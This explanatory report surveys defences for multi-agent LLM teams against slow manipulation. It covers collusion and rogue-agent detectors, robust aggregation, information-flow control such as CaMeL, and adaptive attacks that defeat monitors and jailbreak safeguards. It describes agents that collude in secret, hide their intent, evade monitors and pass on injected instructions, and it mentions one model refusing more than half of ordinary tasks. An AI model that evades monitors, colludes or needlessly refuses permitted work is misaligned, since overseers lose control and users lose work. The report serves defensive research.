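In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions under attack, the share of misbehaving agents rose from 29% to 46% over three rounds. With the G-Safeguard detector, the share ended at about 28%. The detector stopped the attack from spreading but couldn't prevent the first agents from being compromised.

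G-Safeguard was trained on teams of eight agents and also worked in larger ones. In a team of 65, the share of misbehaving agents after three rounds was 51% without it and 12% with it. But when the attack came through a tool and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it, in all four team layouts.

*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on normal conversations alone, because a company may have no labelled attacks to learn from. During training, random noise is added to the numbers representing some agents, and the detector learns to separate these artificial outliers from the rest. In use, it gives a high score to any agent whose messages differ from those of the whole team.

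On GPT-4o-mini teams, BlindGuard's AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94, depending on the attack and the layout. G-Safeguard, which trains on labelled examples, reached 0.94 to 1.00. But when it was trained on prompt injections and tested on poisoned memories, its AUC fell to between 0.60 and 0.64, while BlindGuard reached 0.73 to 0.79 on the same test. Every team in these experiments had three compromised agents, and the detectors always flagged the three agents with the highest scores, so they would flag three honest agents in a clean team.

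BlindGuard also assumes that an attack makes some agents differ from the others. If a supplier raises all ten agents' scores by 0.4 points, the agents stay as similar to one another as before, so none stands out.

### How often they accuse honest agents

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, measured false alarms for both detectors and for their own, AcMAS. AcMAS uses each agent's internal activations rather than the links. It averages the activations from normal runs and flags an agent whose activations point in a direction different enough from that average. The table shows the ranges over five sets of attacks, first for teams that speak in fixed rounds and then for those whose agents work at their own pace.

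| Detector | Recall, fixed rounds | False positives, fixed rounds | Recall, own pace | False positives, own pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 78–82% | 20–26% | 49–55% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 59–63% | 30–35% | 37–42% | 52–56% |
| AcMAS | 93–95% | 4–6% | 92–94% | 5–7% |

In a team with nine honest agents, G-Safeguard would wrongly flag about two of them at each check, or at least four if the agents worked at their own pace. In that setting, BlindGuard flagged honest agents more often than malicious ones. AcMAS would still flag an honest agent about once every two checks.

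Wrongly flagging an agent harms the team if the system removes that agent. In a team of five specialists that answered questions from several documents, removing the flagged agents cut the share of completed tasks from 96% to less than 70%. AcMAS instead pushes a flagged agent's activations back towards the normal average, and the team still completed 96% of its tasks.

Xu and colleagues tested their own system, AcMAS, against competing systems. AcMAS needs access to a model's internals, which commercial providers don't usually offer. The team left for later work attacks that shift the activations gradually.

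Ordinary mistakes can trigger the same alarms. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on agent teams that solved puzzles with no attacker present. About a fifth of the agents' actions were wrong. Without labelled errors to learn from, no detector had an AUC above 0.70. With them, G-Safeguard, which uses the graph of who wrote to whom, reached 0.83, but XGBoost, a standard method that doesn't use the graph, reached 0.88. The graph gave no clear advantage in this test.

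When one mistake led to others, most types of detector were slightly worse at finding the first mistake than at finding the same kind of mistake on its own. They were often better at finding the mistakes that followed. An alarm may therefore point to an agent that repeated a false claim instead of the one that introduced it.

### Agents that hide their intent

A malicious agent can stay polite and do its assigned job while working against the team. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for such agents with methods borrowed from psychology. Their system, AgentXposed, uses a language model to rate every agent from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, including honesty, based on its role and messages. If an agent's ratings later move by more than one point on average, the system asks it follow-up questions modelled on police interviews and looks for contradictions.

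Across four kinds of hidden attack and three team structures, AgentXposed found 56% to 78% of the malicious agents, and 75% to 84% of its accusations were correct. It found up to 95% of agents that attacked openly. Agents that only slowed the team down were the hardest to detect, probably because long-winded agents look much like thorough ones.

These conversations all came from teams under attack. If only one team in 100 had a malicious agent, and clean teams produced false accusations at the same rate as these teams, at most about one accusation in 20 would be correct. The agents also all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so it isn't clear how well the ratings would work for teams that use several models.

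Detectors that read activations seem to do far better. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduced NARCBench, a set of tests in which some agents secretly work together. The paper's method scores each agent with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, and combines those scores into one for the group. The AUC reached 1.00 in the paper's main settings.

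Mohsin and Rahman's *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) found a flaw in such tests. Every colluding agent had been told to collude, and no honest agent had, so a detector could score perfectly just by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The NARCBench probe couldn't distinguish these agents from the colluders (AUC 0.46). Their rebuilt version of AcMAS flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the agents that had refused.

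A probe trained with refusing agents as harmless examples did separate the two groups perfectly. But its AUC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the model's input, which also removed a note that the agent had refused. The timing of the test matters too. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option had an AUC of 0.99 after the vote but detected nothing before it.

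Reading the public discussion did not work as a substitute. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the group's preferred option before the vote. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best monitor of public positions caught 5% of the attempts.

The activations did hold some information about the agents' decisions. Mohsin and Rahman gave all agents the same invitation to collude, let each one choose, and trained a probe on the choices. With the instruction removed, the probe distinguished agents that joined from those that refused with an AUC of 0.73. Used as a monitor, it detected 45% of the attempts to collude at a 1% false-positive rate. Other probes identified agents whose training had given them a collusive goal with an AUC of 0.995, even though no instruction mentioned that goal.

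A detector that recognises instructions still has some value, because the company would want to know that someone is trying to recruit its agents. But it should not remove an agent that refused. It would also miss a supplier that gives only favourable facts, because those facts contain no instruction.

### Drift in a whole population

The operator of a marketplace with thousands of agents may want to know whether the whole population is changing. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) adapts a method that factories use to monitor production lines. At regular intervals, the monitor sends the agents the same questions and measures how much their answers differ from earlier ones. It combines the differences into one number for the whole population and raises an alarm if that number is unusually far from its average. If the number is normally distributed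 and the limit is three standard deviations, about one check in 370 gives a false alarm.

When the average came from a fixed early period, the chart raised repeated false alarms because the agents were learning new facts. Averaging over the most recent 200 steps stopped these false alarms, but the chart then missed slow attackers, as other alarms that retrain on live traffic do. In a test with five agents, the chart caught an agent that took ten steps to turn hostile but mostly missed one that took 800. The slower attack did more lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy.

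The slow attack also worked in much larger simulations. Among 100,000 agents, each with about 1,000 contacts, 100 hostile agents spread a false answer to 57% of the honest ones. Alarms were no more frequent than in runs without hostile agents. These simulations used a simple program instead of the language model. All the hostile agents spread the same phrase, so a search for repeated text might have found the attack even though the chart didn't.

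Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and catch every slow attacker. Questions whose correct answers never change would help, since a fall in accuracy on them can't be legitimate learning. But asking what score a supplier deserves isn't such a question, because the fair score can change.

### When agreement is innocent

Honest agents that run on the same model can agree more often than a group of conspirators would. Suppose each of the ten agents raises a given supplier's score in 10% of weeks. If they acted independently, all ten would raise it in the same week once in ten billion weeks. But if each supplier gets a good delivery report in 5% of weeks and all ten agents respond by raising its score, the company would see two or three unanimous rises a week across 50 suppliers without any manipulation.

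Mixing models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one collection of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Capping the combined weight of agents that share a model limits the effect of their agreement, but doesn't show whether anyone caused that agreement.

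A uniform team can also make real coordination easier to detect. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) tested a monitor designed to detect secret coordination between bidders in simulated auctions. Its AUC was 0.993 when all the bidders ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different ones, probably because normal behaviour varies less among identical agents. With identical bidders, the AUC stayed at 0.917 or above in auctions with up to 100 bidders.

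A test designed to rule out chance can still mislead. In 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki to pass one another answers to research tasks. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tested whether different agents edited the same page within a short time more often than chance would predict. To estimate what chance would produce, the test shuffles the agents' names among the edits many times and, after each shuffle, recounts the pairs of edits that different agents made to the same page within that time.

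Murtuza's first version found strong evidence of coordination, a result that chance would produce about 1 time in 2,000. But it had used the agents' real names to select only pairs of edits by different agents. All 2,286,667 pairs therefore counted as coordination, and no shuffle could produce a higher count. When Murtuza selected the pairs without using the names, the result reversed, and edits close together in time came from the same agent more often than chance would predict.

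The agents had nevertheless coordinated. Murtuza found the vocabulary they used for relaying answers and progress reports in 4,320 edits, about 32% of the total. The coordination was plain in the text of the edits but not in their overall timing. Timing can also falsely suggest coordination, since agents that start their tasks on the same schedule may post at the same time without knowing of one another.

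A better comparison uses agents that share the model, files and schedule but have no contact with the suspected manipulator. The company could give ten fresh copies of its agents the same documents without the supplier's contributions. If the copies also raised the score together, the shared model, files and schedule would be enough to explain the original agreement. The refusing agents in Mohsin and Rahman's experiments provide a similar comparison, because they differ from the colluders mainly in their decision to refuse.

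The company can also measure harm directly. *Colosseum* (2026) measures how far a suspected group's actions depart from the team's shared goal, so agreement that serves the goal doesn't count against the group. For the scoring team, this would mean checking whether the suppliers the agents agreed on later delivered on time, which the company can learn only after it has signed the contract.

All of this is hard when the agents belong to other firms, because the company can't copy them or read their activations. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) presents a detector that works without access to the other firms' models, and sets out the conditions under which such detection must fail.

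## Which defences limit the damage when nothing is detected?

A company can limit the harm from undetected manipulation by combining its agents' scores so that a few bad ones have little effect, making each agent earn its influence, and restricting what the team may do with its conclusions. These limits work whether or not anyone suspects an attack, provided the assumptions behind them hold. However, they also hinder honest work, even when nobody is attacking.

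### Averages and medians

The scoring team averages its ten scores. If two hostile agents give a supplier the maximum score of 100 when the eight honest agents give it 70, the average rises from 70 to 76. Without a maximum score, the two agents could move the average by any amount.

Robust aggregation limits how far a minority can move the result. Its simplest form is the median, the middle score when all scores are sorted. Suppose honest scores follow a normal distribution and hostile agents supply 20% of all scores. They can raise the median most by placing all their scores above the honest ones, and making those scores even higher has no further effect. The median is then the score that 62.5% of honest scores fall below (0.5/0.8), which is about 0.32 standard deviations above the honest median.

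When nobody is attacking, the median is less precise than the mean because it ignores how far the other scores lie from the middle. The median of ten honest agents' scores is about as precise as the mean of seven. The median also suppresses well-founded dissent. If two agents have read a report of forged safety certificates and mark the supplier down by 40 points, the median hardly moves, just as it would if they were lying.

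Robust rules can do harm even without an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, studied machine learning spread over many computers, or workers. Each worker uses its own data to propose a change to a shared model, and a server combines the proposals. In one test, the workers trained a model to recognise handwritten digits from a collection in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. With several median-like rules, the model learned only the two most common digits and never exceeded 75% accuracy, because the rules discarded proposals from workers whose data included the rarer digits.

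### Why the bias returns every round

The limit of 0.32 standard deviations applies to a single decision. If the company adds up weekly changes in the supplier's score, with a standard deviation of 2 points as before, two hostile agents can bias the median by about 0.6 points every week. The supplier would gain the 4 points it needs after seven weeks.

The median gives almost no protection against gentler pushes. Suppose the two agents each add 0.5 standard deviations, or 1 point, to every weekly change they report. This raises the mean by 0.1 standard deviations a week and the median by nearly as much, because the pushed reports lie among the honest ones. Over 400 weekly rounds, the shifts in the mean add up to 40 standard deviations, while random variation in that sum is only about 6.

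The company can find these pushes by tracking each agent's reports separately. After 100 rounds, the average of one agent's reports has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations. Each hostile agent's average is 0.5 standard deviations too high, which is five standard errors. An honest agent's average would be that high by chance about once in 3.5 million cases.

The supplier doesn't need 100 weeks, however. The two agents raise the average by 4 points in 20 weeks, and by then their own averages are only 2.2 standard errors too high. In a team of ten honest agents, at least one would look that suspicious about 12% of the time.

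### What memory adds

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that every rule without memory has this weakness. Their proof covers any rule whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the workers' names in each round. Examples include the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Two slightly high proposals look like ordinary variation unless something links them to the same two workers' earlier proposals.

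In the worst case, the remaining error is at least proportional to δσ²/μ, where δ is the hostile share of the workers, σ² is the variance of the honest proposals, and μ measures how strongly the task pulls a wrong result back. More rounds don't remove this error, and neither do more workers if the hostile share stays the same. As the pull weakens, the possible error grows without limit. A supplier score that adds each week's change to last week's total has no such pull.

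Karimireddy and colleagues repair the weakness in two steps:

1. **Momentum.** Each worker sends a running average of its proposals instead of the latest one. The new average is β times the old average plus (1 − β) times the new proposal, so a β closer to 1 means a longer memory. Honest errors mostly cancel out in this average, while a steady push remains.
2. **Centred clipping.** The server starts from its previous combined result and measures how far each worker's average lies from it. It shortens any distance greater than a chosen radius, then moves its result by the mean of these differences.

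Suppose the previous result was 0 and the radius is 1 point. Eight agents report 0.2 and two report 5. The two high reports count as 1 each, so the new result is (8 × 0.2 + 2 × 1)/10 = 0.36, compared with 1.16 for a plain average. Momentum brings the honest agents' averages closer together, so the company can choose a smaller radius.

The table shows these rules applied to the scoring team. The clipping radius is three standard deviations of the honest running averages, and the two hostile agents stay at that limit every week.

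| Rule | Largest bias per week | Weeks to gain 4 points | Weeks until half of a real change counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 points | 1 | 0 |
| Median | 0.6 points | 7 | 0 |
| Clipping, β = 0.9 | 0.34 points | 12 | 7 |
| Clipping, β = 0.99 | 0.11 points | 38 | 69 |

A longer memory slows the attacker, but it also slows the team's response to real changes. With β at 0.99, a supplier whose deliveries suddenly got worse would keep most of its good score for over a year.

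In tests on image recognition with 25 workers, five of them hostile in most runs, momentum generally improved all the robust rules. Centred clipping did best in almost every experiment. Against two attacks designed to build up over time, it came close to the accuracy of training without attackers. The mathematical guarantee is weaker, covering a hostile share of at most 10%, half the share in the supplier example.

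The guarantee also requires the same workers to be hostile throughout. If the hostile workers can change from round to round, no rule can succeed, with or without memory. A supplier could create this situation by influencing two different agents each week through the documents they read. Over time it would influence every agent equally often, so none would stand out. Registering the participants, which Karimireddy and colleagues suggest as a defence against impostors, wouldn't help, because the agents are honest.

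*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) later showed that centred clipping can give a false sense of security. The server measures each worker's distance from its previous combined result, which it shares with all the workers, so hostile workers can design an attack around that result. Such an attack reduced accuracy in image recognition by up to 33%. The paper also proposed another defence, which withstood this attack and took about as much computation as clipping.

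### Ignoring extremes during a discussion

A robust rule for the final score comes too late if a hostile agent has already persuaded the others, as a single unyielding agent eventually can in a team without anchors. Resilient consensus prevents this by changing how each agent uses what it hears. In the version that Heath LeBlanc, Shreyas Sundaram and colleagues published in 2013, the team first decides how many hostile agents, F, it wants to withstand. Each agent then does the following in every round:

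1. It compares the scores it has received with its own.
2. It ignores the F highest of those above its own score and the F lowest of those below it. If there are fewer than F on one side, it ignores all of them.
3. It averages the remaining scores with its own.

If the network has enough links, the honest agents agree on a score within the range of their starting scores. If they start between 68 and 73, an attacker can't bring them to 74, however long it tries. But if one honest agent starts at 77, the guarantee no longer rules out 74, and a patient attacker can still push the agreed score towards the upper end of the range.

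The condition on the network is that, for any two groups with no members in common, at least one agent must hear from 2F + 1 or more agents outside its own group. Otherwise the two groups might each dismiss the other's scores as extreme and never agree. A fully connected team of ten meets the condition for two hostile agents, because the smaller group has at most five members and each of them hears from at least five agents outside it. A star network fails even for one hostile agent, because the outer agents hear only from the hub.

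This protection takes more communication, since ten fully connected agents have 45 links, compared with nine in a star. As with the median, an agent that has found evidence of fraud can't lower the others' scores by reporting a very low one, so it needs another way to raise the matter, such as asking a person to look at the evidence.

### Influence that agents have to earn

The rules so far treat each agent's score much the same whether or not its past advice was useful. The Influence Limiter, which Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami introduced in 2007, uses later outcomes to decide how much an agent may change. They designed it for sites that recommend films, books or news, where sellers may create false accounts to promote their products. The site first chooses the total damage it will accept, *c*, and the number of false identities it wants to withstand, *n*. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant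 Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a process that works like this:

1. Each rater starts with a credit of *c*/*n*.
2. When a rater gives a rating, the system calculates how far that rating would move the current prediction. It reduces the movement if a mistake could do more damage than the rater's credit covers.
3. When the true outcome is known, the system compares the prediction's error just before and just after the rating. It adds any improvement to the rater's credit and subtracts any damage.

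Suppose the scoring team estimates a 60% chance that a supplier delivers on time, and an agent wants to raise the estimate to 70%. The change would reduce the squared error by 0.07 if the delivery is on time and increase it by 0.13 if it is late. If the agent has only 0.02 of credit, the system lets it raise the estimate to about 61.6%, where a late delivery would increase the squared error by 0.02.

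An agent can therefore never do more harm than the help it has already given plus *c*/*n*, so *n* identities together can't do more than *c* in net damage. A patient attacker can still build up credit for a year and then betray the team, but the team will have gained almost as much accuracy as it loses. Agents earn nothing for repeating what the team already believes, because that doesn't change the prediction. This fixes a weakness in the trust scores that Abedini and colleagues tested, which an attacker could raise just by answering the warm-up questions correctly.

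The system also limits the influence of honest newcomers. If each useful rating raises a rater's credit by a quarter and *c* is 1, a newcomer needs 31 useful ratings to reach a credit of 1 when *n* is 1,000, and 62 when *n* is a million. In general, the information the system discards from each honest rater grows with log(*n*/*c*). Resnick and Sami proved that any system with the same guarantee must discard about this much in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to distinguish an informed rater from a lucky guesser. A system that had to withstand unlimited identities would therefore have to ignore every rater.

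The guarantee leaves three gaps that matter for the supplier:

- It counts only the immediate change in each prediction. A rating that misleads later raters does further harm, which nobody charges to the first rater.
- It adds up errors on all items equally. An attacker could earn credit on 20 small suppliers and spend it on one large contract, unless the company weights errors by the money at stake.
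- It depends on outcomes. The company learns whether a supplier delivers on time only if it buys from that supplier, so it never finds out whether the ones it rejected would have been better.

A later design, *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, is for users who must decide whether to deal with one another. It limits the damage from each malicious user, and an honest user's worst-case loss doesn't depend on the number of users. That loss also grows more slowly than the number of dealings, so the worst-case loss per dealing falls as a user has more of them.

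### DSybil and the price of being wrong

Each user of DSybil, a 2009 design for recommending news stories or shared files, keeps a private trust value for every voter. The items are either good or bad, and the user finds out which after choosing one. Yu, Shi and colleagues, in *DSybil*, set these rules:

1. All voters start with zero trust. If the combined trust of an item's voters reaches a threshold, say 1, the system may recommend it. If no item reaches the threshold, the system recommends one at random.
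2. If a randomly chosen item turns out to be good, its voters who have no trust share 0.5 between them. The system then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it.
3. If a chosen item turns out to be bad, the system halves the trust of all its voters.
4. If an item above the threshold turns out to be good, nobody's trust changes.

The last rule stops false accounts from earning trust by voting for items that the system would have recommended anyway. It also holds back honest voters, because attackers can add votes to a good item until it passes the threshold, and then nobody earns anything from it. Yu and colleagues include this in their worst case and still prove a limit on the expected number of bad recommendations:

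*limit = (1 + 2p)/(p × f) × D × log₂(4 × (W + M)), with the logarithm rounded up*

At least a fraction *p* of the items are good. *D* is the number of like-minded honest voters needed to cover a fraction *f* of the good items. *W* is the largest number of honest voters on any item, and *M* is the largest number of false voters. If half the items are good, five voters cover 60% of them, and *W* is 1,000, the limit rises from 433 when *M* is 1,000 to 1,200 when *M* is ten billion. Yu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth by more than a constant factor.

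DSybil works because a few people cast a large share of the votes. A year of data from the news site Digg contained 44.7 million votes from about 497,000 users. Fewer than five like-minded users covered 60% of the stories, even when only one user in a hundred shared the reader's taste. With ten billion false voters per story and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12% of recommendations were bad, or 4% for readers who had already used DSybil for a month when the attack began.

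A company can't tolerate hundreds of bad contracts the way a news reader can tolerate hundreds of bad stories. The guarantee would allow 433 contracts to all be bad, which is almost nine years of contracts at 50 a year. DSybil and the Influence Limiter suit decisions that are frequent, low-stakes and easy to check, such as which web page an agent should read first. The scoring team could use them to decide whose delivery forecasts to trust, if it checked many small deliveries. For a rare, large contract, the company needs limits that work before it learns the outcome.

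### Separating instructions from data

One defence is least privilege, which gives each agent only the access its task requires. A scoring agent has to read documents and record scores, but it doesn't need to pay invoices or sign contracts. If it can't pay or sign, a supplier that gains complete control of it gets only a false score. The restriction adds handovers, because another agent or a person has to complete the purchase.

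Information-flow control applies a similar idea to data. It attaches a label to each piece of information and passes the label on to everything that information influences. *SPA* (2026) describes the two main kinds of label as confidentiality labels, which keep sensitive data from recipients without permission to see it, and integrity labels, which keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require trustworthy inputs.

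CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this approach to stop prompt injection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe its parts:

1. A privileged language model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and writes a short program for carrying it out.
2. A quarantined model reads the outside content and extracts the information that the program needs. It has no tools.
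3. An interpreter runs the program. It tags every value with its source and with a list of who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's rules.

An instruction hidden in a supplier's document can therefore corrupt the extracted information but can't add a step to the program.

This protection can fail when several agents work together, even if they all use CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a team in which a lead agent asked one agent for job applicants' details and asked another to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the details to an outsider. The lead agent handled the text safely as data, then included it in its request to the second agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the details to the outsider. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL,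 gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and keeps anything from a tool's output out of the instruction channel.

Across five models, each tested on 949 attack cases, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the teams completed when nobody attacked them. The figures for Claude Fable 5 leave out the 52 of 97 tasks that it refused to attempt.

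| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL | Attack success, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91% | 84% | 84% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% | 25% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 42% | 27% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 28% | 13% | 7% | 2.1% |

Most of the lost tasks failed because the program had to be complete before the system had seen any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models generally lost fewer tasks, but still lost some. On a second set of tasks, about industrial equipment, Claude Fable 5's score fell from 88% to 68%. In the table, GPT-5.5 completed almost a quarter fewer tasks with the defence, with no measurable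 gain in safety, because none of the attacks had worked on it even without the defence, though stronger ones might have.

### What an approved plan still allows

CaMeL's main gap against low-and-slow manipulation is that it still lets untrusted data determine which of the program's existing steps run. Suppose the program reads the ten scores for each supplier and buys from the one with the higher average. If one supplier has raised its average to 75 with generous sales copy, the program buys from it, even though the copy contains no hidden instruction and CaMeL is working as designed.

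*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls this branch steering. A fake button, for example, can lead such an agent into a harmful step that its plan permits. COBRA, the defence in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), sets limits for each branch in advance and checks every web request and tool call against them. It blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attack cases on four benchmarks. In the supplier's case, the branch for buying could allow only one trial order of up to $5,000. The company might still choose the wrong supplier, but it would lose less money.

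The company could also apply integrity labels strictly and forbid any purchase that depends on untrusted data. But every score depends partly on the suppliers' own documents, so this rule would block every purchase until a person approved it.

Labels also spread, because an agent that reads a labelled document passes the label on to everything it writes afterwards. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread in teams with persistent memory. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one, since a strict system might block those calls.

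In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, a star layout with five working agents had about 5 percentage points more affected calls than a layout in which agents communicated directly, and a ring had about 3 points more. The star did worse because its messages pass through the hub, which picks up every label and passes it on. Stars are also a poor choice because a hostile hub has far more influence than an agent in a fully connected team.

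Larger teams and direct links reduced the spread, but they gave the company more to monitor. A fully connected team of five agents has 10 links, and a team of twenty has 190. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the affected calls in every layout. Even the ideal layout didn't prevent the spread, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. For the scoring team, that could mean removing the untrusted label from a delivery date once the date matches the warehouse's own record. The simulations used no language models and counted affected calls, not failed tasks, so they don't show how much work a real team would lose.

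Information-flow control also costs money. *SPIDES* (2026) tested a defence for agents that use a web browser and estimated that each task cost $0.37 to $1.42 with the defence and $0.17 to $0.66 without it, depending on the model. An extra dollar or less per task is trivial for a supplier contract, but it would roughly double the cost of running millions of small tasks.

### Spending caps, delays and random audits

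The remaining limits work however the manipulation is done. A **spending cap** restricts how much money the team can commit without a person's approval. Suppose the cap is $10,000 a month per supplier, and the manipulated choice costs 5% more than the best alternative. The company then loses at most $500 a month, or $6,000 if it takes a year to notice. The cap has to apply to the total spent over a period with all suppliers that share an owner. Otherwise a supplier could get around a per-order limit by splitting its sales, and sister companies could each use a separate allowance. A low cap returns much of the work to people, because large orders from honest suppliers also have to wait for approval.

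A **delay** gives the company time to reverse a decision before it takes effect, but it helps only if new evidence arrives in the meantime. Once the supplier has gained its 4 points, it can stop pushing, so another month of monitoring its messages would reveal little. A month-long trial order would show whether it delivers on time. Because the company loses whatever it would have gained by buying sooner, a delay makes sense mainly for acts that are hard to undo, such as signing a long contract or deleting records.

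In a **random audit**, someone repeats a decision using only verified information. This works well against small pushes because the audit measures their total effect. The supplier can hide a 0.4-point push in one message, but it has to raise its average by 4 points to win. Ten fresh agents that score the supplier without its documents can reveal a gap of that size. If each agent's score varies by 2 points from run to run and their errors are independent, their average varies by about 0.6 points.

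Audits also work better against repeated manipulation than against a single attempt. If the company audits 5% of its decisions at random, a supplier that manipulates one decision has a 95% chance of avoiding an audit, but a supplier that manipulates 45 has only about a 10% chance. To deter a single attempt at that audit rate, the penalty would have to be at least 19 times the gain, even if every audit of a manipulated decision exposed the manipulation. Losing the company as a customer may cost the supplier less than that.

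The company can avoid relying on such large penalties by auditing every contract above a certain value and a random sample of the rest. If it signs 50 contracts a year, audits the five largest and samples 5% of the others, it repeats the scoring about seven times. This takes little computation. Most of the cost is the staff time needed to collect verified records and decide whether a gap reflects manipulation or a good argument.

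## Do the defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Many published defences for language models fail once an attacker adapts to them. A few have withstood more than a thousand hours of attack, but mostly from people seeking weapons information, which is easier to recognise than an overly generous score for a supplier. A careful attacker may never trigger an alarm, so a defender also needs to know how much harm an attacker could do without triggering one.

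### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

Researchers often test a defence by running known attacks against it and counting how many succeed. But a real attacker whose first attempt fails will change the attack and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

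Adapted attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones against very different kinds of defence. Against two defences that add protective instructions to the model's input, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95% with adapted ones. Against one that trains the model on known attacks, it rose from 2% to 96%. Adapted attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four separate detector models, and 71% of the time against the fourth. On a selection of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 participants in an online contest collectively succeeded in all of them.

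Fixed tests mislead partly because designers build their defences using known attacks, so a test with similar attacks mostly measures how well a defence handles attacks it was built to stop. Failing such a test is still informative. *Security Stress Test* (2026) describes an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the research organisation FAR.AI, in which low-skill attackers got past the model's built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. An attack published against the previous version worked unchanged.

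Monitors with memory have failed in the same way. Some defences for image classifiers store recent queries and reject new ones that look too similar, because an attacker usually has to send many slightly different copies of an image. The best of these defences had stopped nearly every attack. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) adapted six standard attacks and raised their success rate to almost 100% against all four defences tested. The attacker didn't know which defence was running, so keeping the design secret would not have helped. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derived upper limits on how many attacks such defences can detect and showed how those limits depend on the false positives the defences accept.

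The monitors that read an agent's past messages look for signs of harm instead of near-copies, so they may not fail for the same reasons. But they haven't passed an equally hard test. Azarafrooz had the CSTM-Bench attacks reworded to fool a judge that read one session at a time. The buffer's good result is therefore weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows about it and can dilute it with harmless messages.

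### What a fair test states

A fair test of a defence specifies how much the attacker knows about it. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the whole design, a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. This knowledge can help an attacker even when the defence is already weak. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on MELON, a defence against prompt injection, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

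The **budget** matters because a low success rate per attempt may not stop an attacker who can keep trying. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. The attacker could need fewer attempts if they learn from failures, or more if they keep repeating the same idea.

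When every system eventually breaks, the time it takes to break one is a more useful measure than pass or fail. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time they needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. More capable models were hardly more resistant, and Davies attributed the gains to work on safeguards.

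The test also needs realistic **harmless traffic**, to measure how much the protection hinders ordinary users. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards both refusing harmful requests, including under common adversarial techniques, and answering harmless ones. The best harmless traffic for testing a company's monitor is the company's own. The company can run the monitor silently on live messages to count false alarms, then attack a copy of the team to avoid harming anyone.

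Finally, the test has to define **success**. Laboratories often look for universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in a field. Willison (2026) noted in June that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found one for its Claude Mythos model, and that it called the jailbreak that had alarmed the US government potentially narrow. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they apply and how easy they are to use. The supplier needs only a narrow success, 4 extra points on one score, so a monitor could pass a test for universal jailbreaks and still fail to protect the company.

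### Guardrails that held for longer

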